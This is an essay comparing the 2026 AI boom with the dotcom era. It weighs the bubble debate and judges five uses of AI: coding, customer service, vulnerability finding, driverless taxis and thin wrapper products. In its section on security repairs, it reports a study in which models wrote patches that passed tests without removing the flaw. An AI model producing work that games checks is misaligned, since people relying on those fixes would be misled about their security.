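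The dotcom comparison no longer holds if AI takes over research. BIS describes work by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that economic growth could then keep accelerating, because machines would improve machines. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reply that the slowest task can hold back all the others. If AI designs a drug in a day but testing it on patients still takes five years, the drug arrives only slightly sooner. The internet could not take over research, so its history can't show how likely this acceleration is.

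That possibility matters more for share prices than for particular uses. A 2% chance of becoming worth $90 trillion is worth $1.8 trillion on average, about Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. Furman gives a similar argument as one reason not to act on a belief that AI is a bubble. But a company deciding whether to buy software for its invoices gains nothing from that 2% chance. The third premise holds fairly well for such decisions, because the software still has to work, cost less than it saves and fit how the company operates.

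### Who expects a repeat

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes that could be called a "repeat" of the dotcom era. In the first, AI does less than people hoped, or takes much longer to do it. In the second, its users benefit but its sellers can't earn enough to repay their investors. In the third, AI keeps growing while a few companies win and many others fail. For an insurance company that uses AI to read claims, only the first would be a serious disappointment.

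Most people who expect a crash are talking about investment and share prices. In Fortune (2026), the historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI with the American railway boom that ended in 1873. The railways had borrowed heavily, and when investors stopped buying their bonds, many went bankrupt and a large bank failed. Landymore reports that Gary Gensler, a former head of the American securities regulator, said of AI in November 2026, "It's already a bubble". The economist Servaas Storm expects the bust to be expensive for society as well as for investors. Bernstein thinks AI is "probably a bubble" and worries about the growing debt, but also expects AI to raise productivity significantly.

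On the other side, the investor Ben Horowitz told Streitfeld that AI is already valuable to its buyers. Giuseppe Sette, whose company sells AI to traders, estimated that people were adopting AI 15 to 60 times as fast as they had adopted internet access. Both have a financial interest in AI, though the revenue data centres already earn gives their view some support. Horowitz also argued that so much talk of a bubble was the clearest sign that there wasn't one. That argument is poor because people also talked about a bubble in 2000. On 12 March 2000, two days after the Nasdaq's peak, Krugman published a column comparing share prices to a Ponzi scheme.

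Ed Zitron, a technology writer, thinks AI is worse than the dotcoms. *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) describes a week at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. LG showed a robot that folded laundry very slowly, and Zitron says the company had no intention of selling it. Lenovo hired a huge arena to present an assistant that summarised notifications and set reminders, which phones and other chatbots had done for years. Zitron concludes that companies are selling AI features nobody wants and that journalists are helping them.

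| Person | Is AI useful? | Are the share prices or spending justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Yes, already | Mostly, though some private companies cost too much |
| Furman | Yes | Undecided |
| Krugman | Yes | Doubtful, but uncertain |
| Bernstein | Yes, perhaps enormously | Probably not |
| Zitron | Mostly not | No |

Only Zitron rejects the comparison's first premise, that AI is useful as the internet was. But the household gadgets Zitron cites from a trade show are weak evidence about coding agents or software that reads invoices. Anthropic's thousands of large business customers are stronger evidence that some buyers find AI useful, though not proof, since a company can overspend on something before it has measured the benefit. Landymore reports that one company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, and that many customers have since set tighter limits or moved some work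 to cheaper Chinese models.

Kedrosky raises a more specific doubt about AI's usefulness. Revenue per employee has risen at the largest technology companies, but at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 it has hardly changed since 2019, after inflation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because falling prices can hide gains in output. If each bookkeeper processes twice as many invoices but competition halves the price per invoice, revenue per employee stays the same.

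Share prices can't settle the dispute about usefulness. If they fell by 80% but businesses kept paying for AI at prices that covered its cost, Zitron would be right about the investment but wrong about the products. Horowitz would be wrong about the products if businesses cancelled their subscriptions after measuring the results, even while share prices held, though the shares would probably fall later.

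## Judging particular AI uses by the dotcom record

A company choosing AI software in December 2026 has to decide before it knows which products will last, but it can ask five questions based on the dotcom record.

1. Do buyers already pay for this task in another way? A firm that employs people to answer calls has a budget that software can take over. Nobody had a budget for Flooz's online gift currency.
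2. Does each sale earn money at an unsubsidised price?
3. Has the buyer already made the changes the product needs, or can it make them cheaply?
4. Does the seller have something that rivals can't copy?
5. Could the seller continue if new funding stopped?

The questions about existing budgets and changes in the buyer's business help judge the use, while those about copying and funding help judge the company selling it. The question about earning money on each sale applies to both. If no seller can cover its costs, the use stops until costs fall, but if only one seller can't, its customers can move to another.

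One bad answer can outweigh the rest, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. A seller that loses money on every sale will fail whatever its other strengths, while easy copying hurts the seller but helps its buyers.

### Two internet companies in 1999

Suppose an investor had asked these questions about Webvan in the summer of 1999. Households already paid for groceries, though most did the picking and driving themselves for nothing. Ordering online required little change. But Webvan had hardly any evidence that an order would cover its costs, and it was ordering 26 warehouses that it could pay for only by raising more money. Supermarkets could also offer the same service from their existing shops. The investor would have correctly concluded that online grocery delivery was a promising use if the price could cover delivery, and that Webvan was a bad investment.

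The same investor would have misjudged Google. In 1999 it had revenue of about $220,000 and lost $6.1 million. People paid nothing to search the web, and portals mostly treated search as a cost because a good search engine sent their visitors to other sites. The portal Excite reportedly turned down a chance to buy Google that year for about $750,000. Google had enough cash, since the $25 million it raised in June 1999 was more than its combined losses for that year and the next. But search would have looked like a useful free service and a poor business, because it had no obvious paying customer and no profitable sale. By 2002, advertisers were bidding against one another for clicks.

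The questions failed on Google because they cover only a company's current buyers and way of charging, which can change. They are most likely to fail this way on a product with a huge free audience, as ChatGPT has now, although an AI answer probably costs OpenAI more than a search cost Google. Their correct result for Webvan isn't independent evidence that they work, because they are partly based on its failure.

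### Writing software

Businesses already spend heavily on programmers, so a seller of coding tools doesn't need them to create a new budget. But estimates of how much work AI saves programmers vary widely across controlled experiments, in which researchers choose at random who may use AI or on which tasks.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and gave Copilot to about half of them. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others. A small program written from scratch is an easy case, because there is no existing code to break. Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues later ran experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers doing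 their ordinary work. Access to Copilot raised the number of code changes they completed by 26%, though the true effect could have been from about 6% to 46%.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. This gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

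Those developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI made the returning developers 18% faster, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. They estimate that it made the new developers 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

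The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, or 22 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

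METR then tried other methods, which showed larger gains but provided weaker evidence. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR (2026) also used records from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that tasks were done 1.5 to 13 times as fast with a coding agent as by hand. That overstates the gain in productivity, because people choose tasks that suit the agents, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

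A fixed task removes that choice. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant spent eight working hours making the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group was 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to the next but can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

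Agents now finish some of this work unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code. OpenAI was measuring its own product on its own work, and its staff know best how to use it there. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

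The price matters too. At list prices, OpenAI's heaviest users among its researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day, and the median researcher used $2,400. Over 220 working days, that median comes to more than $500,000 a year, which is more than most companies pay a programmer. OpenAI can afford it because it pays only the running cost, which is well below the list price, and because its researchers are unusually expensive. An ordinary software department would have to be more selective about which work it gives to agents.

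Buyers may also have to change how they check code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After companies adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of work items finished and put into use rose too little to distinguish from zero, and the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Companies chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that companies will get some of the gain only after they reorganise their reviews.

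Writing code looks like a durable use of AI. Buyers have a budget for it, and Anthropic's gross margin suggests it can charge more than its answers cost to produce. It is much less clear which seller will benefit, since Cursor's history shows how quickly a supplier can become a competitor.

### Customer service

Companies also spend a great deal on answering customers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from late 2020. The assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to use them. The researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by an average of 14%, and by about a third among the newest and least skilled agents. The best agents gained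 almost nothing. With the average gain, a company could handle the same number of requests with about 12% fewer hours of work.

That study is about AI that helps a person, and the AI used a model older than ChatGPT. Companies now sell systems that answer by themselves, and there is some evidence that these affect jobs. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, after never falling between 2009 and 2024. Other office work has continued to grow in middle-income countries, so a general slowdown in hiring is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Better websites or a return to normal after the pandemic could still explain part of it.

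A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is small for a job that many people expected AI to take over. The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of call centre work. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which also includes back-office work, was still expanding and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI may be helping such countries by lowering language barriers, which makes it easier for companies to move work abroad. If so, AI could reduce jobs in rich countries while adding some in the Philippines.

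Some companies replaced staff too early. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again, though it kept the assistant for most chats. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, but reversed the decision the next month after finding that it still needed the staff. Both companies kept using AI, but they had overestimated how many customers it could serve without human help.

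The cost difference is large enough to allow for many failures. In 2025, Intercom charged 99 cents for each request that Fin, its AI customer service agent, resolved. A shop that receives 1,000 requests and spends $6 on each one a person answers would spend $6,000 if staff answered them all. If software resolves 500 of them for $495 and staff handle the rest for $3,000, the shop saves $2,505. If 100 of the customers whose requests were counted as resolved then call back and speak to a person, the shop still saves $1,905. The greater danger is that annoyed customers leave without complaining, because that loss won't appear in the customer service budget.

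Answering routine questions about deliveries, passwords and opening hours therefore looks like a durable use of AI, with people handling the rest. A company has to make moderate changes: write down its rules, connect the software to its order records and give customers a way to reach a person. Several sellers can provide the service, so competition will probably pass much of the saving to the companies that buy it.

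### Finding software flaws

AI has become very good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Large companies already pay security testers and offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws, so they have a budget for this work, but finding flaws protects people only if someone then fixes them.

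In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to search important software for security flaws. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may read and reuse its code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and entered 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

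| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, excluding those withdrawn or marked as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger listed 202 fixes on 8 September and gained only 15 more in the next eight weeks. More than half of the open findings were added during those weeks, and some delay in fixing them is normal, but maintainers had fixed almost none of the older findings either.

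The ledger probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck's list of publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many repairs as usual. That figure comes from the company selling the model, but it is plausible because Palo Alto Networks' own programmers can change its code without asking anyone else.

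Checking possible flaws is another obstacle. By early October, Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Anthropic then launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request reports and check them themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used by a vast number of other products, had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports by November. Of these, 19 weren't security flaws at all, six were minor and nine awaited a decision. Other projects may get more useful reports, because experts have already searched curl for decades, but each false report still takes a volunteer's time.

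If AI could also make the repairs, the shortage of maintainers would matter less. According to OpenAI's *Research* page, the company announced on 4 November that it had built a system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and wrote a repair for each. The important figure will be how many of those repairs Linux's maintainers accept.

There is reason to doubt the quality of AI-written security repairs. In a study that began in May 2026, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program worked. Both models had a low success rate, often because they blocked one route and left another open, or wrote code that passed the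 tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose unusually difficult flaws and used models that are no longer the latest, so ordinary repairs may go better.

The use looks durable in companies that control their own code and pay people to repair it. It is still speculative for volunteer projects, which can't pay for the service and now depend on Anthropic to provide it free. Most also lack the staff to act on its findings.

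### Driverless taxis

Passengers already pay for taxis, and some will pay extra to ride without a driver. Obi, an app that compares fares, found in spring 2025 that a ride in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43 with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and $15.58 with Uber. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported. Cities and regulators have to reorganise for driverless taxis, but passengers don't.

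Waymo's safety record is good by two measures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own analysis, published in September 2026, covers 271 million miles and counts only crashes that injured somebody. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports 841 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction that Waymo puts at 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

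These comparisons depend on finding human drivers who face similar conditions. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. People also fail to report many minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 68% or 82%. But driverless cars have still driven too few miles for a confident comparison of deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three even in 271 million miles.

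A system can also perform well on average and still fail in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered an area closed for construction, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. Its cars kept running on city streets, but some trips, such as those to an airport, may take much longer without freeways.

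Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs, so outsiders can't tell whether each ride makes money, but it could. If a car costs $100,000 and gives 20 rides a day for five years, it adds less than $3 to the cost of each ride. A $20 fare would leave about $17 for charging, cleaning, insurance, repairs and the staff who help cars that get stuck.

Waymo's fixed costs are the bigger problem. Half a million rides a week at $20 would bring in about $520 million a year. Alphabet's newer businesses, including Waymo, had a combined operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024. Waymo raised another $16 billion in February 2026, from Alphabet and outside investors.

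Cruise, a rival to Waymo, shows that a driverless taxi service can end when its owner stops funding it. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and in December 2024 General Motors decided to stop funding the taxi service. Waymo has a very profitable owner and driving experience that a new competitor would need years to match. Driverless taxis will probably last in some large cities, but Waymo could not keep expanding at close to its current pace without its investors.

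### Products that add little to another company's model

Many application companies sell little more than access to somebody else's model. A typical product adds a few hidden instructions and a convenient screen, so that a customer can, for example, paste in a job advertisement and get a covering letter. The system that answers dentists' phones would offer more than this if it were connected to each practice's appointment book and rules.

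People want covering letters and summaries, and software can produce them cheaply, but so can a general chat assistant. In October 2023 OpenAI began letting paying ChatGPT users upload PDF files and ask questions about them, a service several small companies had been charging for. OpenAI already had the customers, as Microsoft did when it undercut Netscape.

Churn data fit this account. ChartMogul, which makes software for tracking subscriptions, studied how much revenue AI companies kept from existing customers in 2025. Products priced below $50 a month kept about 23% after a year, while those above $250 kept about 70%. If revenue falls at a steady rate, keeping 23% after a year means losing about 11.5% a month, so an average subscription lasts less than nine months. A customer who pays $20 a month and costs $6 a month to serve would then be worth about $120 before advertising costs. If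 the product kept 70%, the same customer would be worth more than $450.

Price is only a rough guide to how much a product adds to the underlying model. A $30 product may contain much original work, and people who buy cheap software often cancel anyway. RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for mobile apps, reported in 2026 that AI apps kept about 21% of their annual subscribers after a year, compared with about 31% for other apps. That suggests AI apps have a real but smaller disadvantage, some of which may come from people trying a new technology out of curiosity.

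Closures are harder to count. Carta, whose software records who owns a startup's shares, found that 966 of its American customers shut down in 2024, up from 769 in 2023. The count includes all kinds of startups, so it doesn't show how often thin AI products fail. Companies that make these products may also leave a website running for years after they stop working on it, as some dotcoms did.

One such company, Jasper, survived by adding things that ChatGPT didn't offer. It sold marketing text written with OpenAI's models, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Jasper cut staff in 2023 and then concentrated on large marketing departments, which wanted text that followed their brand's rules and passed through their approval process. Most of the tasks that thin products perform will also last, but customers will increasingly get them within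 other products they already pay for.

### Verdicts on the five uses

A use is "durable" in the table below if customers will probably still be buying it in five years, from one seller or another, at a price that covers the cost of providing it.

| Use | Verdict | Main reason | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Durable, but the winning sellers are uncertain | Companies already pay for programming, and the largest seller earns a good margin on its answers | A large trial of late-2026 agents, with a group working without AI, finds no gain in finished software |
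| Customer service | Durable for routine questions, with people handling the rest | Software costs so much less per request that it can fail often and still save money | Companies that count repeat calls and lost customers find that AI costs them more than staff |
| Finding software flaws | Durable in companies that repair their own code, speculative for volunteer projects | Maintainers can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them | Volunteer maintainers accept most AI-written repairs after little checking, or large companies stop paying because the flaws prove unimportant |
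| Driverless taxis | Probably durable in some large cities, but Waymo still depends on investors | Passengers pay full fares and crashes are rare, but revenue is small beside the fixed costs | Waymo's accounts reveal a loss on each ride in its oldest cities, or it pays for its own expansion |
| Products that add little to a model | The tasks are durable, but most of the sellers are not | Customers leave quickly, and model providers can add the same feature | Cheap products keep most of their revenue for a year after a model provider copies them |
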